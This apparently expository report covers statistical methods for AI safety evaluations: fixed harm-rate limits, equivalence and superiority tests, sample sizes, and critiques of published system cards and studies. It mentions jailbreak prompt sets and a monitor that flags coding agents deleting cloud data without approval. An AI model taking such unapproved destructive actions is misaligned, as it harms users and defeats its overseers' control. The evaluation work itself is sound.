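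Bukkapatnam and Karuturi then apply their tests to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited reports of a missing capability are underpowered at the thresholds that the reports' own policy claims imply. These evaluations were too small to support the claims, though the models may still lack the capabilities. For example, if a policy requires a success rate below 1%, a 50-trial test can't show that any model meets it, because even a model that fails all 50 trials can't be shown to have a success rate below 5.8%.

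A test needs more trials when a capability is rare than when it is absent. A model that can't do something has a success rate of zero and always passes a test that allows no successes, so 299 trials are enough for a 1% limit and the power is 100%. A model that manages an attack once in 200 attempts is also within the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of passing the same test.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many capabilities at once. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the tests. With ten capabilities, each test gets 0.5%, and the minimum number of trials for a 1% limit rises from 299 to 528. Developers need this correction only if they announce whichever capabilities turn out to be absent, as with separate limits for several kinds of harm.

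### What recent system cards support

Developers publish most of their harm rates in system cards, the testing reports that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers one model in two configurations with different safeguards. Anthropic tested the model on single requests that were harmful or clearly violated the company's usage policy, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The card reports the share of these requests for which the response did not facilitate the harm.

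That share was 94.67% (± 0.73%) with no added instructions through the API, the service developers use to build the model into their own products. It was 99.53% (± 0.08%) on the company's own site, claude.ai, where standing instructions apply. The harm rates are therefore 5.33% and 0.47%. The next table gives the lowest safe limit that each of these and some other Anthropic results would support at the 5% level, assuming that "±" marks a two-sided 95% interval and that Anthropic scored one output for each election prompt.

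| Model and test | Reported harm rate | Lowest limit supported |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, all harmful requests, API | 5.33% | 5.9% |
| Fable 5.1, all harmful requests, claude.ai | 0.47% | 0.54% |
| Mythos 5.1, 300 election requests, API | 0.33% | 1.6% |
| Haiku 5.5, 300 election requests, API | 0% | 0.99% |
| Opus 5, child safety requests, API | 0% | Unknown without n |

In the first two rows, the same underlying model passes a 1% limit in one case and fails it in the other. The claude.ai instructions account for the difference, so a claim that the site is safe doesn't carry over to another company's product built on the API. The 5.33% also depends on a strict definition of harm. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative and says many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. The tests also left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies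 in production.

For these two rates, the interval is a reasonable basis for a limit if Anthropic calculated it correctly, because the rates are not extremely close to zero and the samples appear to be large. But the section gives neither n nor k, so readers can't check the calculation. If the outputs were independent, an interval of ±0.73 points around 5.33% would imply about 3,600 outputs, and ±0.08 points around 0.47% would imply about 28,000. The same calculation for an older model, Claude Opus 5, on the API gives about 53,000. These numbers may differ because Anthropic ran different numbers of items, averaged over repeated runs or allowed for correlation among prompts, and each explanation would affect how far to trust the limit.

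The missing counts matter more when harm is rarer. For child safety, Anthropic reports a harmless rate of 99.90% (± 0.15%) for Fable 5.1 on the API, an interval that extends above 100%. For Opus 5 it reports 100% with no interval, so readers can't tell whether the data support a harm-rate limit of 1% or 0.1%.

For election requests, the card does give the number of harmful prompts, 300. Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67% (± 0.66%) on the API, which matches one harmful response in 300 with an interval based on the normal distribution. That interval puts the harm rate at no more than 0.99%, just under a limit of 1%. But the exact one-sided upper bound for one in 300 is 1.57%, so the data don't show whether the model's harm rate is above or below 1%. If Anthropic had run 473 prompts and found one harmful response, the model would have passed.

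A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, did pass. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests, both on the API and on claude.ai. That is one more than the 299 clean items that a 1% limit requires. The two models' verdicts differ because of a single response, which is no evidence that Haiku 5.5 is safer.

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra raises the same problem. OpenAI reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, which use manipulative prompts to seek forbidden hacking help. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If each request not refused counts as a harm, Astra's harm rate is 8.5%. The upper limit this rate can support depends on the number of requests, which the announcement doesn't include. The limit would be about 12.5% with 200 independent requests and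 about 9.6% with 2,000. OpenAI also describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, which is a claim of superiority and sets no upper limit on the harm rate. In a note about its alignment tests, added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Even exact counts can be ambiguous if the developer doesn't say what it counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's card for Claude 2, an earlier model, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. As a rate per prompt, this supports a limit of 2.8%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic sampled five for each prompt, 1,640 in all. The card doesn't report how many of these were harmful. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its responses was harmful,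 the number of harmful responses could be from 4 to 20, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%.

Repeated runs are still common. In a test of harmful coding requests, Anthropic ran 61 requests 10 times each, and Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the time. The 610 outputs carry less information than outputs from 610 different requests would, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again.

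Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures from leading developers found only one result that gave both an exact numerator (k) and denominator (n) for a yes-or-no harm rate. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the items were correlated. Kaur proposes a template for each category of harm, which includes n and k in the same unit, the number of responses per prompt, the exact upper limit and a second limit adjusted for correlation. Kaur says developers already have everything the template requires. That is true of n and k but optimistic for some of the other entries, such as how often the same prompts draw harmful output from a model known to be capable of producing it.

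## Showing that two models have similar harm rates

Developers who compress, speed up or update a model after testing it want the earlier safety results to still apply. To support this, they need to show that the original and changed models have similar harm rates. The difference here is the changed model's harm rate minus the original's, and m is the margin.

### Separate prompts or shared prompts

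In an independent (unpaired) design, each model gets its own random sample of n prompts. The chance errors in the two observed rates are unrelated, so their variances add. If both harm rates are p, the observed difference has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/n.

In a paired design, both models answer the same n prompts. A prompt scores +1 if only the changed model's output is harmful, −1 if only the original's is, and 0 if the verdicts agree. The observed difference in harm rates is the average of these scores.

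The variance of a score is its average square minus the square of its average. The square is 1 when the verdicts differ and 0 when they agree, so the average square is the discordance rate, q. If the true difference is d, the observed difference therefore has a variance of (q − d²)/n. When the two harm rates are equal, d is 0 and the variance is q/n. The harm rate then affects the variance only by limiting how large q can be.

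*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the range of q for two medical tests on the same patients. The lowest q can be is the difference between the two rates, and the highest is its value when the verdicts are unrelated. For two models with harm rates of 1%, q therefore ranges from 0 to 1.98%. At 1.98%, pairing gives the same precision as separate prompts. q could exceed 1.98% only if the models tend to fail on different prompts, and even then it can't be more than 2%.

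*Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) describes what makes q fall at the low or high end of its range. If every prompt has the same 1% chance of drawing a harmful output, two runs of the same model will differ on 1.98% of prompts, and pairing gives no benefit. If 1% of prompts always draw a harmful output and the rest never do, the results of two identical models will never differ. Real models probably fall between these extremes. If both models have a harm rate of 1% and the discordance rate is 1%, half of the prompts that draw a harmful output from one model also draw one from the other.

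Pairing also requires scoring both models the same way. Singh found that applying a different rule for extracting answers to the same outputs raised one model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### The power of an equivalence test

If the true difference is zero, the variance per item, σ², is 2p(1 − p) for separate prompts and q for shared ones. The standard error is σ/√n, and the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the observed difference. TOST therefore supports equivalence when the observed difference is less than m − 1.645σ/√n from zero.

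Divide this by the standard error. If the true difference is zero, the observed difference in standard errors follows the standard normal distribution, and the test passes when it is less than m√n/σ − 1.645 from zero. With Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal value is below x,

power = 2Φ(m√n/σ − 1.645) − 1.

The power is zero if m√n/σ is 1.645 or less, because the interval is then too wide to fit within the margin. In the earlier example with 500 separate prompts per chatbot, if both true harm rates were 2%, the power would be 92% with a margin of 3 points, 46% with 2 points and zero with 1 point.

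For 80% power, the test may fail 20% of the time. The failures divide equally between the two ends, so Φ has to be 0.9, which corresponds to 1.282 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² σ²/m².

A non-inferiority test can fail only at the upper end, so the whole 20% can fall there. Φ then has to be only 0.8, and 0.842 replaces 1.282:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² σ²/m².

The next table shows the results of both formulas for two models that each have a true harm rate of 1%. The margin is 0.5 percentage points, the significance level is 5% for each one-sided test, and the power is 80%.

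| Design | Items for equivalence | Items for non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts, per model | 6,780 | 4,900 |
| Shared prompts, 1.5% discordance | 5,140 | 3,710 |
| Shared prompts, 1% discordance | 3,430 | 2,470 |

With 1% discordance, pairing cuts the equivalence test from about 13,560 outputs to 6,860, counting both models.

These counts assume that the models are equally safe. If the changed model is actually worse by 0.1 points and discordance is still 1%, the equivalence test needs about 4,040 shared prompts. If the model is worse by 0.25 points, half the margin, the test needs about 9,890. The equivalence test needs just as many prompts if the changed model is safer by the same amount, because the difference is then equally close to the lower end of the interval. A non-inferiority test needs fewer prompts if the changed model is safer, about 1,720 for a 0.1-point improvement.

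The developer therefore needs a good estimate of the discordance rate before choosing n, which a pilot run on both models can provide. Rerunning the original model on the same prompts gives a rough minimum, since a changed model's results will usually differ from the original's at least as often as the original's results differ between runs.

### When the models almost never disagree

When two models never disagree, the simple formula gives an interval of zero width. Tango's method avoids this in the same way as the Wilson interval, by calculating the standard error from the limit being tested.

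If two models agree on all n shared prompts, Tango's 90% interval extends 2.71/(n + 2.71) on each side of zero. The interval fits within a 3-point margin with at least 88 prompts, and within a 0.5-point margin with at least 539. The 539 is far below the 3,430 in the table because it requires the models to agree on every prompt. Two models with 1% discordance would be expected to disagree on about five of the 539.

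Tango's method matters most when all the disagreements go against the new model. Tango simulated 30 to 80 pairs with a margin of 10 points. The new treatment was worse by exactly the margin and never succeeded where the old one failed. Two tests based on the simple standard error wrongly passed the new treatment 9% to 19% of the time, instead of 5%. Tango's test did so about 4% of the time.

It can still be slightly too lenient for a very rare harm. Suppose the original model is never harmful and the changed one is harmful on 3% of prompts. The chance that the two models never disagree in 88 prompts is 6.9%, so evaluators would need 99 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

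### How compressed models compare with their originals

Most of the data on discordance comes from tests of ability. Singh's data show that models can disagree on many items even when their accuracy is similar. Across 1,707 combinations of model and task, the median discordance rate was 12.0%, about five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 percentage points. In one case, a compressed model had the same accuracy as the original on 198 geography questions, although it got 34 wrong that the original had got right and 34 right that the original had got wrong.

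Singh then tested each combination for equivalence within 2 points, and for a significant difference:

| Result | Community models from 2023 (1,398) | Newer models from one vendor (309) |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent within 2 points | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The columns add up to slightly more than 100% because 11 combinations were both significantly different and equivalent. About 71% of all combinations were neither.

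Much of this uncertainty comes from small tests. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, accounts for 1,311 of the combinations, and each subject is a separate test in Singh's data. At MMLU's median discordance of 14%, TOST can't show equivalence within 2 points with fewer than about 950 questions, even if the observed difference is zero, and the geography test has 198. These results are therefore weak evidence of how often compression really changes accuracy by more than 2 points, but they show how often the published data are insufficient to tell.

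Singh also calculated how many questions would settle it, but the counts are too low. They are meant to give 80% power when the true difference is zero, but the formula uses 0.842, the value for a one-sided claim. For a two-sided claim, these counts give 60% power (2 × 0.8 − 1). Reaching 80% takes about 1.39 times as many questions.

*Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) supports the correction with an exact calculation. When the true difference is zero, the paper halves the permitted failure rate, from 20% to 10% for 80% power, which changes 0.842 to 1.282. In one example, the standard deviation is 0.20 and the margin is 0.2231, the logarithm of the drug regulators' limit of 1.25. The exact calculation gives 15 people per group, with 82% power, and 100,000 simulated studies gave the same power. The formula gives 14 with 1.282 and 10 with 0.842.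 The exact count is slightly above 14 because the standard deviation also has to be estimated from a small sample.

The next table corrects some of Singh's counts, for a margin of 2 points, a true difference of zero and a 5% significance level.

| Test set | Median discordance | Singh's count (60% power) | Corrected count (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 519 | 720 |
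| GPQA (difficult science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 3,000 |
| All combinations | 12.0% | 1,855 | 2,570 |

The correction doesn't affect Singh's point that discordance, not difficulty, determines how many questions are needed. GPQA is harder than MMLU for these models but needs about a third as many questions. The 1,040 it needs is still more than five times the size of GPQA Diamond. The correction also doesn't change the saving from pairing. Giving each model separate questions would require between 2.3 and 14.7 times as many per model, depending on the test set.

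Singh audited 16 published equivalence claims, and none gave a margin. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six quoted a measured result. None of the sources released answers to individual questions for the tasks in its claim, so outsiders can't calculate the discordance.

Singh had to estimate the discordance rate from similar models, which was possible for 11 claims. Ten of them were tested on enough questions for a 2-point margin, even after the correction. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the popular compression method GPTQ, was tested on 1,838 questions, fewer than the 2,010 Singh calculated were needed. Singh left this case open because the discordance rate could plausibly be lower, which would reduce the requirement to 1,364. The correction raises the two requirements to about 2,780 and 1,890, so the test falls short of both. The compressed model may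 still be equivalent to the original, but the test had less than an 80% chance of showing it.

An equivalence result for one compressed copy of a model doesn't automatically cover another copy made by the same method. Compression methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use a small sample of text to decide how to round a model's numbers. In a controlled experiment, Singh compared the two methods on four models and two test sets, repeating each comparison with five random samples of text. In five of the eight comparisons, the choice of sample changed which method scored higher.

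The two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by an average of only 0.58 points on GSM8K, but disagreed on 17.7% of questions. Singh used 1,000 questions, but at that rate of disagreement, showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take about 3,780 if the true difference were zero.

### Speculative decoding and a margin of 3 points

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (June 2026) applied its 3-point equivalence margin to three pairs of models. For each pair, it compared the larger model's output with and without drafts from the smaller one. Each pair answered 953 prompts, of which 485 tested ability and 468 tested safety. The safety prompts were 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreak prompts, 198 questions about social bias and 50 questions that invite common misconceptions.

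With strict checking, 10 of the 1,404 safety verdicts changed across the three pairs. Even if all ten had changed for the worse, the upper end of Tango's 90% interval would be about 1.2 points, assuming the comparisons were independent. The pooled safety results therefore support a much tighter margin than 3 points.

The results for individual tasks are less secure, although the study counts all its safety tasks as passing. Its published script uses only the totals for each version, so it ignores the fact that both versions answered the same requests. On AdvBench, one of the large models refused 79% of 100 requests both alone and with a drafter. An unpaired 90% interval around that zero difference would extend about 9.5 points on each side, which is too wide for the margin. A paired interval would extend 2.6 points on each side if the two versions agreed on every request, which is just narrow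 enough. For the 50 misconception questions, even a paired interval with perfect agreement would extend 5.1 points on each side, which is too wide.

One of the study's equivalence results can't be right under either design. When the study changed the number format used in the calculations, one model's score on the jailbreak prompts rose from 40.8% to 43.5%. The study marks this 2.7-point difference as equivalent within 3 points, which requires the interval to extend less than 0.3 points above the estimate. Since the discordance must be at least 2.7%, an interval that narrow would take at least about 7,900 shared prompts, but the run produced only 4,006 outputs for that model pair across all tasks.

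The study's best evidence comes from a more direct test. It trained a drafter to prefer harmful answers, so that on its own it refused only 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the normal drafter. It then paired each drafter with the same large model. All 4,006 outputs were identical with both drafters, character for character, as they should be under strict checking without randomness. A consistent judge gives identical texts the same verdict, so no margin is needed for those prompts. A margin is still needed to generalize to new prompts, and to settings with randomness, which the study didn't test.

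### SafeStart's non-inferiority rule

*SafeStart*, from November 2026, tested a change that does affect safety. It ran mixture-of-experts models with about two thirds of their usual experts. The models received 472 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and a similar set, HarmBench, each with instructions not to refuse. A judge model labeled the outputs, and the paper compared them request by request with the original model's. The harm rate rose by 18.4 points on Qwen1.5-MoE (from 46.6% to 65.0%), 9.5 points on OLMoE and 6.6 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

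The proposed remedy runs all the experts while the model reads the prompt and produces its first eight tokens (words or parts of words), then runs fewer. The paper tested it on 889 new requests that had not been used to design it. The analysis plan, fixed on October 28 before the models answered any of these requests, applied the paper's 3-point non-inferiority rule with Tango's interval.

| Model | Rise with fewer experts | Rise with the remedy | Non-inferior within 3 points |
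|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 points | 0.6 points | Yes |
| OLMoE | 10.3 points | 0.8 points | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 points | 2.6 points | No |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite's estimated rise is below 3 points, but the data don't rule out a true rise of 3 points or more, so the model doesn't pass.

The paper also measured the discordance rate between two runs of the same model. It reran the original models on the first 472 requests in a different order, with no deliberate randomness in the choice of words. Small numerical differences still changed the verdict on 20 requests for Qwen1.5-MoE (4.2%), 21 for OLMoE (4.4%) and 36 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite (7.6%).

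By the power formula, a 472-request test at the 5% level would show that DeepSeek-V2-Lite is equivalent to itself within 3 percentage points only about 53% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 730 requests. At the same discordance, a non-inferiority rule applied to the final test's 889 requests would have about 94% power if the remedy didn't raise the true harm rate, and about 70% if it raised the rate by 1 point.

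### What 3 points means at a harm rate of 1%

For Qwen1.5-MoE under this jailbreak, a 3-point margin would allow the harm rate to rise from about 47% to 50%, a relative increase of about 6%. For a model with a harm rate of 1%, the same margin would allow a rise to almost 4%. Over a million outputs like those in the test, the number of harmful ones could rise from 10,000 to almost 40,000.

Without a jailbreak, some models in *SafeStart* have harm rates this low. Qwen3 produced harmful output for 1.3% of these requests, and GPT-OSS for 1.7%. A 3-point margin would let Qwen3's rate more than triple and GPT-OSS's almost triple.

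A larger test would not solve this. Suppose an update raises a model's true harm rate from 1% to 3%. With about 2,410 separate prompts per model, a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of passing the update, and more prompts would make a pass more likely. The test would be working correctly, because the true rise of 2 points is within the margin.

The lower end of a 3-point equivalence interval is also meaningless for such a model, since a harm rate of 1% can't fall by 3 points. To show that the model's behavior hasn't changed in either direction, the developer needs a margin smaller than the original harm rate.

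A smaller margin requires more prompts. For two models with true harm rates of 1%, the equivalence formula gives about 190 separate prompts per model for a margin of 3 points, at the 5% level and with 80% power. A margin of 0.5 points requires 36 times as many, or about 6,780. If the margin is kept at half the original harm rate, the number of prompts rises as models get safer. At a harm rate of 0.1%, with a margin of 0.05 points, the same test requires about 68,400 prompts per model.

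## How the item counts compare with those of a superiority test

A developer who announces that a new model is safer than the last one is claiming superiority. According to Kaur, the most common claim in safety reports is a 50% reduction, so the main example here is a fall in the true harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### The superiority formula

Let p1 be the old model's true harm rate and p2 the new model's. If each model gets its own n prompts, a one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when

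n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)².

For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the two variances add up to 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875. Dividing by the squared difference, 0.000025, gives 595. Multiplying that by the squared bracket, about 6.18, gives about 3,679 prompts per model. In a test of that size, the old model would produce about 37 harmful outputs on average and the new one about 18.

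A two-sided test at the 5% level puts 2.5% in each tail, so the critical value is 1.960 instead of 1.645. This raises the multiplier to 7.85 and the number of items needed to about 4,670 per model.

Some textbooks and programs use a slightly different formula, which calculates part of the standard error as if both groups had the same average rate. Marley-Zagar, White and colleagues (2023), in *artbin*, compare the two formulas on a trial of whether the drug Anturan reduces deaths in the year after a heart attack from 10% to 5%. With 90% power and a two-sided 5% level, one formula gives 578 patients per group and the other gives 582. For the two chatbots, the alternative formula gives 3,681 prompts instead of 3,679, a much smaller difference than a wrong guess about the true rates would make.

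### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

In July 2026, Kaur calculated how often eight public test suites would detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% in an old model to 0.5% in a new one. For each suite, Kaur simulated 8,000 comparisons of the two models, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Suite | Items | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
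| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

The other four suites fall between XSTest and SafetyBench, so none reaches 80%. AdvBench's figure is low because a model with a 1% harm rate produces only about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. If the old model produces five, the difference is significant only if the new model produces none. A drop from five to one, which is a fall of 80%, would not be enough.

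Kaur assumes a 1% base rate for all eight suites rather than measuring it on any of them, so the table's results differ only because the suites have different numbers of items. Kaur acknowledges that the exact percentages depend on the assumed rates. XSTest and SafetyBench don't directly measure how often a model writes something harmful, but Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

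The same suites do much better at a higher base rate. Half of them have adequate power to detect a fall from 8% to 4%, which by the formula takes only about 433 prompts per model. AdvBench is large enough, but HarmBench is slightly too small.

Kaur's simulation also gives each model separate random prompts. Evaluators using a public suite would normally run both models on the same prompts, and a paired test could then have more power. With 1% discordance, the superiority test needs about 2,470 shared prompts. The lowest possible discordance is 0.5%, which would mean that the new model never fails on a prompt that the old one handles safely. Even then, an exact paired test needs about 1,340 prompts for 80% power, more than twice as many as AdvBench contains. Pairing would improve the audit's results, but a suite of a few hundred prompts would still be too small.

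Small comparisons are adequate when the effects are large. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which compares the safety of AI agents under different prompts, had about 252 observations per model in each condition. That was enough to detect differences of 10 to 13 percentage points with 80% power, and the main effects it found were between 21 and 57 points. By contrast, in *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of claims about self-improving models, an apparent 10-point change in how often a model refused harmful requests disappeared when the test grew from 10 prompts to 50. The larger test could still detect only changes of about 11 points or more, so it couldn't rule out a 10-point change.

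### The designs side by side

The table below compares five designs at two base rates, R = 1% and R = 0.1%. In the tests of one model, R is the safe limit. In the comparisons between models, R is the old model's true harm rate, and the margin for non-inferiority and equivalence is half of R. Each model in a comparison gets separate prompts. Every one-sided test uses the 5% level, and every design has 80% power except the one that allows no harmful outputs. The larger counts are rounded.

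| Design | Assumed true rates | Items per model, R = 1% | Total | Items per model, R = 0.1% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no harmful outputs allowed | R/2 (22% power) | 299 | 299 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| One model, some harmful outputs allowed | R/2 | 1,940 | 1,940 | 19,440 | 19,440 |
| Superiority | Old R, new R/2 | 3,680 | 7,360 | 37,100 | 74,200 |
| Non-inferiority | Both R | 4,900 | 9,800 | 49,400 | 98,800 |
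| Equivalence | Both R | 6,780 | 13,560 | 68,400 | 136,800 |

The 299-item test is small because it does little to protect good models from failing. The fairer one-model test still needs far fewer items than any comparison of two models, because the evaluators chose the safe limit, so it has no sampling error. The old model's harm rate is an estimate, and its error adds to the new model's. If the two errors were equally large, a comparison would need twice as many items per model and four times as many in total. Here the ratios are about 1.9 and 3.8, because the new model's lower rate has a smaller variance. A developer who already has a very large sample from the old model, with the same prompt source and judge, can avoid collecting most of the extra items. As that sample grows, the number of new outputs needed approaches the 1,940 needed for a fixed limit.

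The item counts for superiority and non-inferiority differ only because the variances differ. Both tests must distinguish values 0.5 percentage points apart, but the non-inferiority row assumes two models at 1%, while the superiority row assumes one at 1% and one at 0.5%. Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018), in *Superiority and non-inferiority*, call it a misconception that non-inferiority trials have to be much larger. They point out that the two calculations are symmetrical if the margin equals the improvement that the superiority trial is designed to detect.

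For the same variance and distance, the item count depends only on the multiplier:

| Test at the 5% level, with 80% power | Calculation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided superiority or non-inferiority | (1.645 + 0.842)² | 6.18 |
| Two-sided difference | (1.960 + 0.842)² | 7.85 |
| Two-sided equivalence, true difference zero | (1.645 + 1.282)² | 8.56 |

An equivalence test therefore needs about 39% more items than a one-sided test for a difference and 9% more than a two-sided one. The same substitution of 1.282 raised Singh's counts.

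These comparisons are fair only if the significance levels match. Medical researchers often judge non-inferiority by a two-sided 95% interval, which is a one-sided test at 2.5%. At that level, the 4,900 prompts in the table increase to about 6,220.

### When the distances are not equal

In practice, the margin is often much smaller than the improvement a developer hopes to show. Suppose a developer wants to show that an update to a model with a 1% harm rate changed that rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the true rate is still 1%, an equivalence test needs about 169,600 prompts per model, 46 times as many as the superiority test for a fall to 0.5%. A non-inferiority test needs about 122,400. Almost all of this increase comes from testing for a distance of 0.1 points instead of 0.5, because dividing the distance by five multiplies the count by 25.

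A superiority test also needs many prompts to detect an equally small improvement. Showing a fall from 1% to 0.9% takes about 116,300 prompts per model. Dunn and colleagues argue that both kinds of trial should be designed around the same difference, the smallest that would matter to patients. They say that superiority trials sometimes seem to need fewer patients because investigators plan for the effect they expect, and choose an optimistic value to keep the trial small. A developer who plans to detect a halving of the harm rate may be making a similarly optimistic choice.

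A non-inferiority test can also need far fewer items than a superiority test when the new model is better. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) gives an example in which the standard treatment works for 50% of patients and the margin is 5 points. With 90% power, a non-inferiority trial needs about 2,100 patients per group if the treatments are equally good, but only about 1,000 if the new one works for 52.5%. A superiority trial would need nearly ten times as many patients as the smaller trial to show that 2.5-point benefit.

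For a model whose harm rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, a non-inferiority test with a 0.5-point margin needs about 920 prompts per model, a quarter as many as the superiority test. An equivalence test with that margin has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many prompts it uses, because the true difference lies exactly at the lower end of the equivalence interval.

A developer can also claim a minimum improvement. Marley-Zagar and colleagues call this "substantial superiority" and say that vaccine trials increasingly use it. The null hypothesis is that the new treatment is better by no more than a stated amount. If the true rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, showing a fall of more than 0.25 percentage points takes about 14,700 prompts per model, four times as many as showing any fall at all.

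When a test looks for a rise in harm, its power determines how often evaluators miss a real danger, so the usual 80% is harder to defend. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns studies of whether AI helps people cause harm, recommends at least 95% power for this reason. It also recommends an equivalence test when the result is not significant. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 6,100 prompts per model to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% with 80% power, and about 10,700 with 95% power. A non-inferiority test with a 0.5-point margin already limits the chance of passing a model with that rise to 5%.

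### Safer than before, or safe enough

A superiority test compares a new model's harm rate with an old model's, while a fixed-limit test compares it with a set value, so a model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the safe limit is 1%, and evaluators run 2,000 separate prompts on each of two models. The old model produces 80 harmful outputs and the new one 40. The one-sided p-value for the improvement is about 0.0001, so the new model is significantly safer. But its observed harm rate is 2%, with a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound of about 1.5%, so the data also show that it is above the limit.

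In another case, the old model produces 7 harmful outputs and the new one 6. The p-value for an improvement is about 0.39, so the evaluators can't claim that the new model is safer. They can still certify that its harm rate is within the limit, because the upper confidence limit on that rate is about 0.59%. If a developer's old model had a harm rate of 0.3%, showing that a new one had halved it would take about 12,300 prompts per model. As models get safer, a fixed limit becomes easier to meet, but further improvements become harder to detect.

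Kaur describes comparison as harder than certification, which is true of the designs in the table but not of every model. If an update cuts the harm rate from 4% to 0.8%, about 280 prompts per model are enough to show an improvement with 80% power. Certifying that the new model's harm rate is below 1% would take about 14,000 prompts, because 0.8% is so close to that limit.

If the new model is safer than the old one, and the old one was within the limit on the same source of prompts, then the new model is also within the limit. This conclusion depends on both claims, so if each has a 5% risk of error, the conclusion's risk can be as high as 10%. Testing the new model's outputs directly against the limit is simpler. With its 3,679 outputs from the superiority test and a 1% limit, evaluators could allow up to 26 harmful outputs, and a model with a true harm rate of 0.5% would pass about 96%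 of the time.

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol is large enough to test for both equivalence and superiority at a rate near 0.1%. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, with simulated tool responses. A monitor flagged severe misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol received 73 severe flags (0.135%) and Astra 34 (0.063%). Even if no task drew a flag for both models, the one-sided p-value for the improvement would be about 0.0001.

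Whether Astra's rate is acceptable depends on a limit that OpenAI didn't state. If the tasks were independent, the exact upper confidence limit on Astra's rate would be about 0.083%. The data would then show that the rate is below 0.1% and above 0.04%, but not whether it is above or below 0.05%. These are rates of flags on simulated internal work, and OpenAI advises against treating them as a direct measure of safety for outside users.

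The choice of hypothesis can affect how researchers read nearly identical results. Dunn and colleagues describe two trials that compared the HIV drug raltegravir with older drugs in patients whose initial treatment had failed. In SECOND-LINE, a non-inferiority trial with a 12-point margin, raltegravir's success rate was 1.8 points higher (95% interval −4.7 to 8.3), and the investigators concluded that it was an acceptable alternative. In EARNEST, a superiority trial, raltegravir's success rate was 4.2 points higher (−2.4 to 10.7), and the investigators concluded that replacing the older drugs had no advantage. Both intervals exclude a loss of 12 points and include zero, so either trial could have supported both conclusions.

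Schumi and Wittes explain that investigators can test for non-inferiority and then, if that succeeds, for superiority, without lowering the significance level for either test. Evaluators can do the same with a fixed limit. If they decide beforehand to test for superiority only after the new model has passed the test against the limit, the chance of making any false claim stays at or below 5%.

Harm rates can drift upward if each model is compared only with the previous one. Suppose an update raises the observed harm rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, with 50,000 separate prompts per model. The 90% interval for the rise is about 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, so the new model is both significantly worse and non-inferior within a 0.5-point margin. Schumi and Wittes describe how a series of such results can gradually reduce a drug's benefit, a problem medical researchers call "biocreep". If every update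 truly added 0.2 points, five of them would double the harm rate to 2%, even though each model would be non-inferior to the one before it. With a fixed limit of 1.5%, the third update would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

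## Choosing the limit or margin

A fixed limit stops harm rates from creeping upward, but the test can't be used to choose that limit. If a judge finds 10 harmful outputs in 500, the data support the claim that the harm rate is below 3.4%, but not that it is below 3%. Whether 3.4% is acceptable depends on how many people use the model, what they ask for and how much damage harmful outputs do. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also take their threshold for a dangerous capability as given.

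### Expected harm

Safety engineers describe a risk by its probability and severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends doing the same for AI, and criticizes developers for treating resistance to a particular set of prompts as safety in general. It proposes combining benchmark rates with estimates of how often users make such requests, because two systems with similar scores can pose very different risks in use.

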